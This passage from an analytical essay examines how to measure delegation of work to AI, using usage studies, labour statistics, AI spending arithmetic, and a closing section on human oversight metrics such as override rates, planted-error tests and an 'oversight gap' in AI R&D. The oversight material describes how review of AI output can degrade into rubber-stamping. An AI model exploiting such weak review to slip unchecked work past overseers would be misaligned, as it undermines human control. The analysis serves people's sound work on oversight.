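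New users can also change the average without anyone changing their habits. Between November and February, personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35% to 42% of conversations and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Some students were on winter break, and Anthropic reported that a wave of sign-ups had brought in more casual users. Business Data Solutions links the sign-ups to Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements. According to the same summary, 38.1% of conversations were directive among people who had joined within the past six months, compared with 29.4% among earlier users. If newcomers' share of conversations grew from 30% to 50% and neither group changed its habits, the overall directive share would rise from 32.0% to 33.8%.

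People who have used Claude longer may delegate less because they have learned that collaborating with it gives better results. They may also have been different from newer users from the start, and people who tried Claude and gave up are no longer in the data. The finding still counts against Anthropic's suggestion a year earlier that experienced users would automate more.

### Businesses and the API

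Appel and colleagues found a much larger contrast between chat and business use. In August 2025, 77% of the API records they sampled showed automation and 12% showed augmentation, while Claude.ai conversations were split about evenly between the two. Businesses build Claude into systems that supply the information, collect the answer and pass it on, often without a person taking part in the exchange. API records are therefore a natural place to look for work that has moved from people to AI.

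But the two figures count different things. A chat record is a whole conversation, while an API record is a single request and its response, which may come from the middle of a longer exchange. Anthropic has no information linking a request to the ones before it. If a lawyer revises a contract with Claude over ten rounds in another company's app, the sample may contain only one of those rounds, which could look like a simple instruction. So the gap between 77% and half probably overstates the difference in how people work, though nobody outside Anthropic can tell by how much.

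The API sample also came from customers who generated roughly half of the API traffic that reaches Anthropic directly. It would not include a business that buys access to Claude through a cloud company.

The March edition reported that the automated share of API use fell sharply in February 2026, while the augmented share rose only slightly. If both statements are right, most of the lost automated share must have moved to records that fit neither category. The likely cause is Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software for its users. It had come to make up a large part of the API sample, and it breaks one programming job into many small requests, which Anthropic labels separately. PPC Land, a marketing news site, also attributes the fall to how Anthropic classifies such workflows. The fall probably does not mean that businesses took work back from AI. In the same three months, the shares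 of API use devoted to automated sales outreach and to automated trading at least doubled.

### One prompt in place of thirteen rounds

By mid-2026, users were giving Claude many tasks it could work on for a long time without them. For its June 2026 edition, Anthropic therefore added a label for what each conversation produces, such as an explanation, a report or an app. It also grouped ordinary chat with Cowork, a product for longer tasks, and compared that group with Claude Code.

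The difference is clearest for blog posts. In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of exchange, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. The requests were similar, but people using Claude Code left far more of the work to Claude.

Overall, Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 kinds of output that Anthropic compared, and the average difference was 0.37 points on the five-point scale. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same kind of task, and the rest from differences in what they were making. Claude Code users also chose Anthropic's more capable models more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points among people using the same mid-range model, Sonnet. The product seems to affect delegation more than the model does, although people who want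 to delegate may choose Claude Code for that reason. A single prompt also doesn't prove that nobody checked the article. Separate studies of Claude Code look at who makes the decisions.

When people move work between products, the automated share of chat conversations can rise or fall. Suppose there are 100 chat conversations, half automated and half collaborative. If 20 of the collaborative ones move to Claude Code and become automated, the automated share of chat rises from 50% to 62.5%. If 20 of the automated ones move instead, it falls to 37.5%, even though people are delegating as much as before. Only a total across all products would show whether delegation had changed, and the main text of the June edition doesn't give one.

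Anthropic also began to sample conversations continuously. Its earlier samples each covered about a week, so a holiday or an advertising campaign could easily affect them. In the new data, personal use rises from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May.

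### The survey of Claude users

Usage records don't show what people think is happening to their jobs. In April 2026 Anthropic launched a survey of Claude users and linked their answers to their conversations from mid-May to early June. Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions per person and excluded anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 people.

People who delegated more, measured by their share of automated sessions, were more likely to expect AI to improve their pay, job security, chances of finding another job, autonomy, contact with other people and sense of meaning at work over the following year. The association was strongest for pay and for finding another job. They also thought AI could already do more of their work, and expected it to do even more in a year.

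The result doesn't show that delegating is good for people's careers, because enthusiasts may be more willing both to hand over whole tasks and to make optimistic predictions. Anthropic tried to account for this by controlling for how long each person had used Claude, reasoning that enthusiasts sign up early, and the result barely changed. But length of use is a weak stand-in for enthusiasm, particularly since the March edition had found that people who had used Claude longer delegated less.

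The respondents were also an unusual group. Computing and mathematical workers made up roughly 30% of them, compared with 4% of US employment, and only 12% of respondents were women. Anthropic invited a random sample of users but excluded infrequent ones, and those invited chose whether to answer. Someone who had lost a job to AI and stopped using Claude would not have appeared.

Sampling so few sessions also adds noise. If a person automates exactly half of their sessions, a random sample of 20 will give a figure below 40% or above 60% about a quarter of the time. Such noise usually weakens measured relationships, so the true link between delegation and optimism could be stronger than the survey found, whatever its cause.

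Among all respondents, 68% said they learned more with AI and 57% said it made their skills more valuable. Heavy delegators were more likely than others to say AI made their skills more valuable, and about equally likely to say they learned more. Anthropic acknowledges that these are self-assessments and that respondents' skills could be eroding anyway. For example, a new employee who has only corrected Claude's drafts may sincerely feel that they are learning.

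### OpenAI's and Microsoft's categories

Studies of other companies' users would help show whether Claude's users are typical. OpenAI published its main study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, in September 2025. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues had a model classify messages from individual users' accounts by purpose, also without people reading them. They found that 49% were "asking" for information or advice, 40% were "doing", meaning the user wanted a finished output such as an email or a piece of code, and 11% were "expressing", which covers messages with neither aim. Among work-related messages, "doing" made up 56%.

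OpenAI's 40% for "doing" can't be compared directly with Anthropic's roughly 45% for automated conversations, because OpenAI classifies use by what the person wants and Anthropic by how the person and the AI work together. A letter that someone writes with an AI over five rounds counts as "doing" under OpenAI's method but as augmentation under Anthropic's.

The companies also count different units: one counts messages and the other counts conversations. Suppose the same person also asks five quick questions, each in a new conversation. Half of their ten messages are "doing", but only one of their six conversations is. Neither company's published split can be converted into the other's.

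*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is a Microsoft study of 200,000 Copilot conversations from the first nine months of 2024. Like Anthropic, the researchers used O*NET, but they classified each conversation twice, once by what the user was trying to do and once by what the AI did. When an officer asks how to map flood risk, for example, the officer is trying to make a map and the AI is teaching. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities had nothing in common. Anthropic's main method assigns each conversation a single task, so it can't make this distinction between helping with a job and doing it.

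Microsoft also used broader work activities than Anthropic's individual tasks, and combined its results into a score for how applicable AI is to each occupation. That score reflects both how well the AI performed and how often people used it, so it doesn't measure delegated work. Microsoft's later study, *It's About Time* (2025), covered 37.5 million Copilot conversations from January to September 2025, but it sorted them by topic, intent, time and device, with no equivalent of automation.

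Broad patterns are easier to compare across companies than levels are. In January 2026, Anthropic found that coursework made up a larger share of Claude use in poorer countries, and personal use a larger share in richer ones. It noted that Microsoft had found a similar pattern for school and leisure. Because the two companies have different users and classify use differently, their agreement is some evidence that the pattern is real. There is no similar agreement yet on whether people are delegating more.

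### When the share falls and the volume rises

Nearly all of these figures are shares, and the share of conversations that are automated can fall while their number grows. Suppose people have 100 conversations with an AI in one month and 50 are automated. A year later they have 300 in a month, and 45% are automated. That is 135 automated conversations, 2.7 times as many as before. Someone who looked only at the share would conclude that people were moving away from automation, although they had handed over far more work.

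The growth in automated conversations is the new share divided by the old one, times the growth in volume:

(45% / 50%) × 3 = 2.7

If total volume tripled from 100 to 300 conversations, the number of automated conversations would stay at 50 only if their share fell from 50% to 16.7%.

In OpenAI's data, the share of ChatGPT messages related to work fell from 47% to 27% between June 2024 and June 2025. But total messages rose from about 451 million a day to 2,627 million over the same period, so work-related messages more than tripled, from about 213 million a day to 716 million.

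The same reasoning applies to comparisons between countries. Appel and colleagues found that people in countries with heavy Claude use tended to automate a smaller share of their conversations, even after accounting for differences in their tasks. But in August 2025, Singapore's use per working-age person was about 17 times India's. If, hypothetically, 40% of conversations were automated in Singapore and 60% in India, Singapore would still have had about 11 times as many automated conversations per working-age person.

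Readers of the Anthropic Economic Index can't make this correction over time. Most of its samples contained a million conversations regardless of how many took place that week, so readers can't work out the total from the published shares. A monthly count of conversations for each product would solve this part of the problem, and companies can publish such counts, as OpenAI has done for messages.

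Even a full count would treat a two-line translation and a day's programming as one conversation each. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) counted hours instead, and found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Counting hours captures growth that an automation share would miss, but an hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of human work. One person can run several agents at once, an agent may finish in minutes what would take a person all day, and some of what it produces is discarded.

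## Looking for delegation in economic statistics

Official statistics cover whole economies, whereas each AI company's records cover only its own users. But these statistics count businesses, jobs and money, so economists have to infer how much work has moved to AI. The table lists the main statistics and how long after the event they usually appear.

| Statistic | Definition | Delay |
|---|---|---|
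| US Census Bureau business survey | Share of businesses with employees that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18 days |
| European business surveys | Share of enterprises with 10 or more employees that use AI technologies | About six months or more |
| US unemployment by occupation | People who have no job and are looking for one, grouped by their last job | A few weeks |
| Payroll records | People on company payrolls, by age and occupation | About six weeks |
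| Labour share | Employees' pay as a share of national income | One to two months after the quarter ends, with later revisions |
| AI share of GDP | Income that AI systems earn | No agency publishes it |

### How many businesses use AI

The Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, from a rotating panel of 1.2 million. According to Kent Applied, 25.0% of US businesses were using AI in the two weeks to November 1, 2026, up from 17.3% a year earlier. By then, the Bureau had replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. The share fell from 24.6% just before that change to 24.2% just after. It had fallen by more in early 2026, from 18.9% to 17.5% in two weeks, with no change of wording, so the new term doesn't seem to have confused many people.

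Small movements in the survey have misled people before. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo used it for a chart that appeared to show large companies turning away from AI. Willison redrew the chart a year later, by which time the share of firms with at least 250 employees that used AI had risen from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

The headline figure also counts every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) adds a survey of individuals, in which about 41% said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. The surveys differ in their questions and methods, which may explain the gap. Some people may also use AI at work without their employers knowing.

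European statistical agencies survey businesses about their use of AI once a year. The share of EU enterprises using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. The 2025 figure came out on December 11 of that year, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat: Close to 9% of businesses in Bulgaria use AI* (2025). Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) covers AI use in spring but was published on November 26. The Finnish share had grown by 17 percentage points in a year, so the previous figure was badly out of date by the time the new one was published.

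Germany's federal statistics office, Destatis, reported in *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) that 37% of firms used AI, up from 26% in 2025. Two months earlier, the digital industry's trade association, Bitkom, had put the share at 57% in *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026). Part of the difference is that Bitkom counts only firms with 20 or more employees, as dpa-AFX's *Mehrheit der Unternehmen nutzt KI* (2026) notes, while Destatis starts at 10. That probably doesn't explain all 20 points, because in the US survey firms with 10–19 employees and firms with 20–49 are less than two points apart. The German trend should therefore be read from one series, and comparisons with the United States should account for the American figure including businesses with one employee.

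Businesses have become better at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared firms' plans with what they reported six months later. In late 2023 firms expected their use to grow more than it did, but by the end of 2025 their forecast of just over 20% was close to the result of just over 21%. The reasons early adopters gave for using AI were less useful for predicting what happened in their industries.

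### What AI could do and what people use it for

An adoption survey can't distinguish a firm that uses AI to tidy its emails from one that has handed its bookkeeping over to AI. Measures of exposure are more detailed because they are based on individual tasks. Theoretical exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do. Observed exposure, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, is the share that people already do with Claude, with automated and work-related use given more weight.

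Suppose a planning officer's job has ten tasks and AI could do eight of them, so theoretical exposure is 80%. According to usage records, officers use AI for four of the tasks. They hand over two completely and work with the AI on the other two. If a collaborative task counts as half, observed exposure is (2 + 1)/10, or 30%.

In computing and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94% and observed exposure is 33%, according to the technology analyst Brian Solis. Observed exposure can be much higher in individual occupations, such as programmers (75%) and customer service representatives (70%). The observed figures cover only Claude, so they miss tasks that people do only with other companies' models. Like the Economic Index's figures on how widely AI has spread, they also don't measure how much of an occupation's work has moved to AI.

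In its survey of Claude users, reported in June 2026, Anthropic also asked what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Close to six in ten chose a higher band for the following year than for the present, and over a third expected that AI could do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. These answers are forecasts about capability from people who already use AI a lot. Observed exposure is a closer measure of delegation, and economists have used it to look for effects on jobs.

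### Employment in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of an effect comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a Stanford study that used monthly records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Among workers aged 22–25, employment in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers held steady. Because this decline is relative, the number of young workers in exposed jobs could have fallen by less than 16%. For example, if the number in less exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 110, the number in exposed jobs would have fallen from 100 to about 92.

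Several details suggest that AI caused the decline. It occurred mainly in occupations where AI automates work, and it remained after the researchers excluded technology firms and jobs that people can do remotely. They also controlled for shocks to each firm, so a bad year for a whole company can't explain the decline. But that control wouldn't account for a cause that affected junior programmers more than other young staff at the same company, such as hiring too many junior programmers during the pandemic.

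In their March 2026 paper on observed exposure, Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but they did find tentative signs of slower hiring at ages 22–25. TechInformed notes that they corrected a chart of this hiring that had swapped the labels for the most exposed and unexposed groups. Switzer, an Australian business site, relays other possible explanations from the paper: young people may have stayed in their existing jobs, gone into other occupations or returned to study.

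In July 2026, McCrory, who heads economics at Anthropic, looked again with newer data and saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, summarises the evidence: unemployment was 4.2% in June, job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people, and unemployment had not risen more for workers in occupations exposed to AI than for others. McCrory didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see AI's effect on jobs, but his reading does not fit well with the warnings of its own chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years.

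Businesses' own reports are mostly consistent with McCrory. Tabarrok notes that in the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of all firms told the Census Bureau that AI had increased their employment, and 2.0% said it had decreased it. Nine in ten of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed saw no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the past three years.

McCrory also accepts that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs has softened, which can happen while unemployment stays steady. US statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked as a programmer can't be counted as an unemployed programmer. The group is also small. If young workers in exposed occupations held 2% of all jobs, losing 16% of those jobs would cut total employment by about 0.3%. The national figures are good evidence against mass displacement by mid-2026, but a change at the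 entry level could easily not show up in them.

### Fewer new hires at 58 companies

Interviews can reveal some of what employment figures miss. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers held 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, notes that most of the hiring reductions came from companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they once would have needed, and about a third came from leaving posts empty after people resigned.

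One company introduced an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. The company delegated a large amount of work to AI without anyone losing a job, and no statistical agency records posts that a company planned but never advertised. Another company decided it didn't need junior analysts because its executives could use AI to query the database themselves. Junior technical posts have also become a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring, according to Wilmers and colleagues.

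Contractors seem to be affected sooner than employees. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that nine companies cut outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services. Many of those contractors were abroad, so American employment figures would not include them.

The interviews also suggest that managers don't always know how much work AI is doing. One executive discovered that employees were hiding the ten hours a week it saved them so they could walk their dogs. They had little reason to be open about it, since only 7% of the AI uses with a clear benefit directly benefited employees, while 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs. If this behaviour is common, surveys that rely on managers will undercount delegation.

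The researchers chose the companies for variety, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate for the whole economy. Every company was also a paying customer of the firm that ran the interviews. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) adds that a smaller number of companies said they were hiring more because of AI. Elsewhere, there have been large layoffs attributed to AI. Switzer cites WiseTech Global, an Australian software company that said in February 2026 that it would cut about 2,000 jobs over two years because of AI, though a company can have other reasons for cuts that it presents this way.

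### Capability has grown faster than use

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., *Remote Labor Index*, October 2025) helps distinguish the work AI could take over from the work people have handed to it. AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and the score is the percentage of projects in which the agent's result is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at first. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

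The best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, while the share of US businesses using AI rose by less than half. The two percentages measure different things and can't be subtracted from each other, but capability clearly grew much faster than adoption. The index would give the same result if no client ever bought an AI's work, as would the time horizons published by the research organisation METR, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete.

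Clients have good reasons to hold back from using AI. With a success rate of 41%, more than half of the projects still fall short of professional quality, and someone has to find out which ones. If checking a design takes a client nearly as long as briefing and supervising a freelancer, the AI may not be worth using even when it's almost free. Work inside companies also rarely comes as a finished brief with all the files attached.

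People can also delegate work that AI does badly. In the Anthropic interviews, one company's chief investment officer found that AI-generated financial forecasts relied on outdated assumptions. A capability score is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much people delegate.

### Why spending understates delegation

National accounts have no category for the AI share of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues want to track. When a company pays for an AI service, the payment becomes revenue for a software or cloud business, and the wages the company saves become part of its profit unless it lowers its prices.

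Even spending on AI is hard to find in economic statistics. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has asked the Census Bureau to add an item for AI spending to its annual survey of businesses. The Bureau was instead planning to remove some of the detail it collects on software spending. Better data would help, but when AI is cheap, spending figures can greatly understate how much work is delegated to it.

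Suppose a company has a wage bill of 60, which pays for 100 equal tasks at 0.60 each. It moves 20 of them to AI, which does each one for 2% of the former cost.

- Wages for the remaining 80 tasks: 80 × 0.60 = 48
- AI for the other 20 tasks: 20 × 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.24
- AI's share of spending: 0.24 / 48.24 = 0.5%

AI now does 20% of the tasks and takes about 0.5% of the money. If s is the share of tasks that have moved and c is AI's cost as a fraction of the human cost, AI's share of spending is

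sc / (1 − s + sc)

With c at 2%, the share stays low until people have handed over nearly everything.

| Tasks done by AI | AI's share of spending |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 15% |
| 99% | 66% |

Spending can even fall while delegation grows. If the company moves another 20 tasks to AI and the price drops to 0.5% of the human cost, AI does twice as many tasks as before, but spending on AI halves from 0.24 to 0.12.

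Delegated work could instead be valued at what people used to charge for it. The first 20 tasks would then be valued at 12, or 20% of the old wage bill, which matches the share of tasks. But this method overstates delegation when cheap AI leads people to order work they would never have paid a person to do. For example, a company that has AI summarise every meeting would be counted as having replaced note-takers it never employed. An accurate count would require knowing which tasks a person previously did, which neither invoices nor national accounts record.

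### Labour share and influence

The labour share could show some of the delegation that figures for AI spending miss. If the company in the example sells its output for 100 both before and after the change, wages fall from 60% of its income to 48%. Of the 12 it no longer pays in wages, AI suppliers receive 0.24 and its owners receive 11.76. In a whole economy, the labour share would fall less if the displaced workers found other paid work, and some of the saving would reach customers as lower prices.

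But the labour share also moves for reasons unrelated to AI. It fell in the United States during the 2000s, well before today's language models. Self-employment also complicates the calculation, because statisticians have to estimate how much of a plumber's income, for example, is pay for work and how much is a return on the van and tools.

Suppose AI did cause labor's share of income to fall from 60% to 48% in a country of 100 people with a total income of 100. Whether people also lost influence would depend first on who owns the companies. If everyone earns the same wage and owns an equal part of every company, each person still receives 1. If wages are equal but ten people own all the companies, the combined income of the other 90 falls from 54 to 43.2, and their influence over what the economy produces shrinks with their spending.

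A tax of about 21% on the owners' capital income, paid out to the other 90, would restore their spending to 54. Their bargaining position would still be weaker, because the work they could withhold earns 43.2% of the economy's income, down from 54%, and the rest of their living would come from a government that could stop paying.

Votes give them some protection, since 90 people out of 100 can elect a government that keeps the tax. This works as long as elections determine what governments do, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that link to weaken when states need their citizens less. A falling labour share is therefore a reason to examine ownership, taxation and elections, but it doesn't by itself show that influence has fallen. The offshore contractors are in a worse position than any of these 100 people. Someone abroad who loses work because an American company started using AI can't vote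 in American elections and has no claim on the taxes the company pays there.

A steady labour share would also be weak reassurance. In the imaginary planning office, the council lost most of its influence while the office still employed ten officers, so the officers' contribution to the labour share need not have changed.

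## Checking whether humans still review and overrule AI

A researcher can check whether people still control an institution's decisions by looking at what reviewers do with the AI's work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it, for example by checking AI output for errors. A reviewer who approves the output without doing either is rubber-stamping it, but that approval looks the same in the files as a careful one.

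### Override rates and review times

The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that people reject or change. It is easy to calculate from an office's records, but it depends on the AI's accuracy as well as on people's attention. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the share of wrong ones that reviewers override, and f the share of correct ones that they override by mistake. Then

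override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

The table applies this to three invented offices.

| Office | AI wrong (e) | Wrong advice overridden (d) | Correct advice overridden (f) | Override rate | Errors that get through, as a share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful officers, weak AI | 10% | 90% | 1% | 9.9% | 1% |
| Careful officers, better AI | 2% | 90% | 1% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Inattentive officers, weak AI | 10% | 20% | 1% | 2.9% | 8% |

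The second and third offices override the AI almost equally often, but the third lets through 40 times as many errors. If the first office's override rate fell from 9.9% to 2.9%, its manager couldn't tell from the rate alone whether the AI had improved or the officers had stopped looking. A high rate doesn't prove good review either, because officers who distrust the AI may reject sound advice. And if any edit counts as an override, an officer who only fixes punctuation will appear to be reviewing carefully.

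Review time per decision is most informative when it is very short. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-word report takes 20 minutes to read, so an officer who approves it in two minutes hasn't read it all. A long review time is much weaker evidence of careful reading, because the officer may have left the file open while doing something else. Averages can also mislead, since ten reviews averaging ten minutes might be ten careful readings of short reports, or nine one-minute approvals and one 91-minute review. It helps to check whether officers spend longer on a report about a tower block than on one about a garden shed.

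### Appropriate reliance

Psychologists and computer scientists distinguish over-reliance, which is following the AI's advice when it is wrong, from under-reliance, which is rejecting the advice when it is right. In a typical experiment, people answer a question, see the AI's advice, and then answer again.

When the answers are numbers, researchers often calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If an officer expects a new shop to attract 40 cars an hour, the AI says 60, and the officer settles on 55, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. This measures how much the officer relied on the AI, but not whether that reliance was appropriate. For questions with right and wrong answers, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures of appropriate reliance in 2023. Relative AI reliance is how often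 people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose officers judge 100 old applications whose correct outcomes an expert panel has already settled.

| Officer's first answer | AI's advice | Applications | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | 70 |
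| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 75%, and relative self-reliance is 2/8, or 25%. The advice helped the officers, raising their right answers from 78 to 87. But they also gave up six of the eight correct judgments on which the AI disagreed with them. The AI alone would have scored 90, so this office would get more right answers by accepting all of the AI's advice. Officers who always knew when to trust the AI would score 98, so human review could still add up to eight right answers to the AI's score.

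These measures need an agreed right answer, which many planning decisions don't have. They also require people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. That uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save, and it probably makes people think harder than they would in their usual work, with a finished draft in front of them.

### Planting 50 errors

A more direct test is to put known errors into the AI's work and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Software engineers have planted bugs since the 1970s to estimate how many real ones remain.

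Suppose the planning office plants 50 errors in AI drafts over three months, such as a wrong site area or a missed objection from a neighbour, and officers catch 35. The catch rate is 70%, but 50 errors is a small sample. The table gives 95% Wilson confidence intervals for several possible results.

| Caught, out of 50 | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
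| 45 | 90% | 79–96% |
| 35 | 70% | 56–81% |
| 25 | 50% | 37–63% |
| 5 | 10% | 4–21% |

Fifty planted errors are enough to distinguish an attentive office from one that approves nearly everything, but too few to reliably detect a moderate decline. If officers caught 28 in the following quarter, the catch rate would have fallen 14 points, from 70% to 56%, with a 95% interval from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, the office would need to plant nearly 190 errors each quarter. The intervals also assume that each error is an independent test. If one careless officer received 15 of the 50, the true uncertainty would be larger.

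The result helps to interpret the override rate. Suppose officers also corrected 21 real errors in 1,000 reports. If they catch 70% of real errors too, the reports contained about 30 and officers missed about nine. If the catch rate is between 56% and 81%, they missed between 5 and 16.

This works only if planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Crude errors make reviewers look better than they are. Before the committee votes, the office also has to remove any planted errors that officers missed. It should tell staff that tests take place, but not when. The warning will change how they work. In a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. The office would then be measuring how staff review when they know they may be tested, which is fine if the office keeps the programme running.

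Some of the planted errors should be about policy. After the council votes for more flats near the station, the office could plant a well-argued report that recommends refusing them on the old grounds. It would contain no factual errors, so an officer could catch it only by remembering what the council now wants. Such tests also create the disagreements between people and AI that researchers need to identify decisive coalitions.

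### The oversight gap

A catch rate leaves out work that never reaches a reviewer. Chan and colleagues consider oversight more broadly, in companies that use AI in their own AI research and development (R&D). They define oversight demand as the amount of oversight a company needs, and oversight capacity as the amount it could achieve with its staff, expertise and tools. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves.

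Suppose a team's AI-written code needs 100 hours of careful review a week. The engineers have 60 hours free for it, but they spend only 40 because a release is due. The gap is 60 hours, and the team could close 20 of them without hiring anyone. If the AI then writes twice as much code, the gap grows to 160 hours even though people review as much as before.

Hours alone can't measure real oversight, and the paper offers no unit for the gap. It also doesn't say how much oversight is enough, because people disagree about how much delay and expense better oversight is worth. It considers only what would raise or lower the demand. The gap is therefore more a way of organising evidence than a quantity anyone can calculate today.

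The paper proposes 14 metrics, and four of them deal directly with human review and approval.

| Metric | What the company records | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | For each major decision, such as starting a training run, what the AI contributed and how people oversaw it | Staff may play down the AI's part |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, including reviewing AI output, as sorted by tracking software | Time at a screen doesn't show mental effort |
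| Defects by level of review | For a sample of AI outputs, how people reviewed each one, what defects it had, and when they came to light | Existing checks may find human errors more easily than AI errors |
| Permission lists | Which actions AI systems may take, and what human approval each one requires | Approval may be a formality |

The survey on high-stakes decisions would record whether an AI generated the options that people chose from (agenda control) and whether people adopted its recommendation with little change. Lists of what AI agents are permitted to do are among the easiest data to compile, because any company that runs agents has already had to decide this.

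Defect records come closest to measuring the gap, and Chan and colleagues expect them to take the most effort. They could also be misleading, because companies usually review their riskiest changes most closely. The reviewed code may show more defects than the rest both because it was riskier and because reviewers were looking for them. A company could avoid this by randomly assigning the level of review for a sample of low-risk changes.

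The metrics are more informative together. For example, Chan and colleagues would be seriously concerned if AI took part in more major decisions while the defect rate rose. But many of the metrics lag behind the automation they measure. The companies being measured would also collect most of the data themselves, and they have some incentive to understate how much they have automated.

### What AI developers report about themselves

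Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. The most quoted figure is the share of code that AI writes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that put it at 75% or more. As of May 2026, Claude had written over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase.

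The amount of work people delegate to AI doesn't show how much of it they check. An engineer can have Claude write nearly everything and still read every line. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and most said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Bodkin and colleagues report that a year later, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its R&D work, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. They point out that a person can do all this without understanding the result, and they quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who reports barely looking at raw code any more.

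Comparing the hours worked by agents and employees gives a rough idea of how thinly people have to spread their attention. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that in March 2026 agents at Anthropic worked more hours than employees for the first time. In August the ratio was 6 to 1, so an employee who only watched agents would have ten minutes for each hour of agent work. According to a Korean summary of the study, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026) ("Employment changes inside Anthropic"), the ratio in the research organisation was 19 to 1, which would leave about three minutes.

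Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents produce. For non-technical employees, a week's output would take about half a working week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the figures by department:

| Department | Hours to read a week's agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
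| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

The estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token, the unit of text that AI models produce. An hour's reading covers 15,000 words, or 20,000 tokens, so 424 hours is about 6.4 million words per person per week. An engineer who did nothing but read for a 40-hour week would get through about 9% of that.

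Nobody needs to read everything agents write, because a lot of it is intermediate text that has no effect on the final product, so the estimate doesn't measure the oversight gap. But 250 words a minute is a speed for reading ordinary prose, and people usually need longer to check code or a contract. The figures do show that engineers can't oversee agents by reading everything, so they have to decide what to look at or let software decide.

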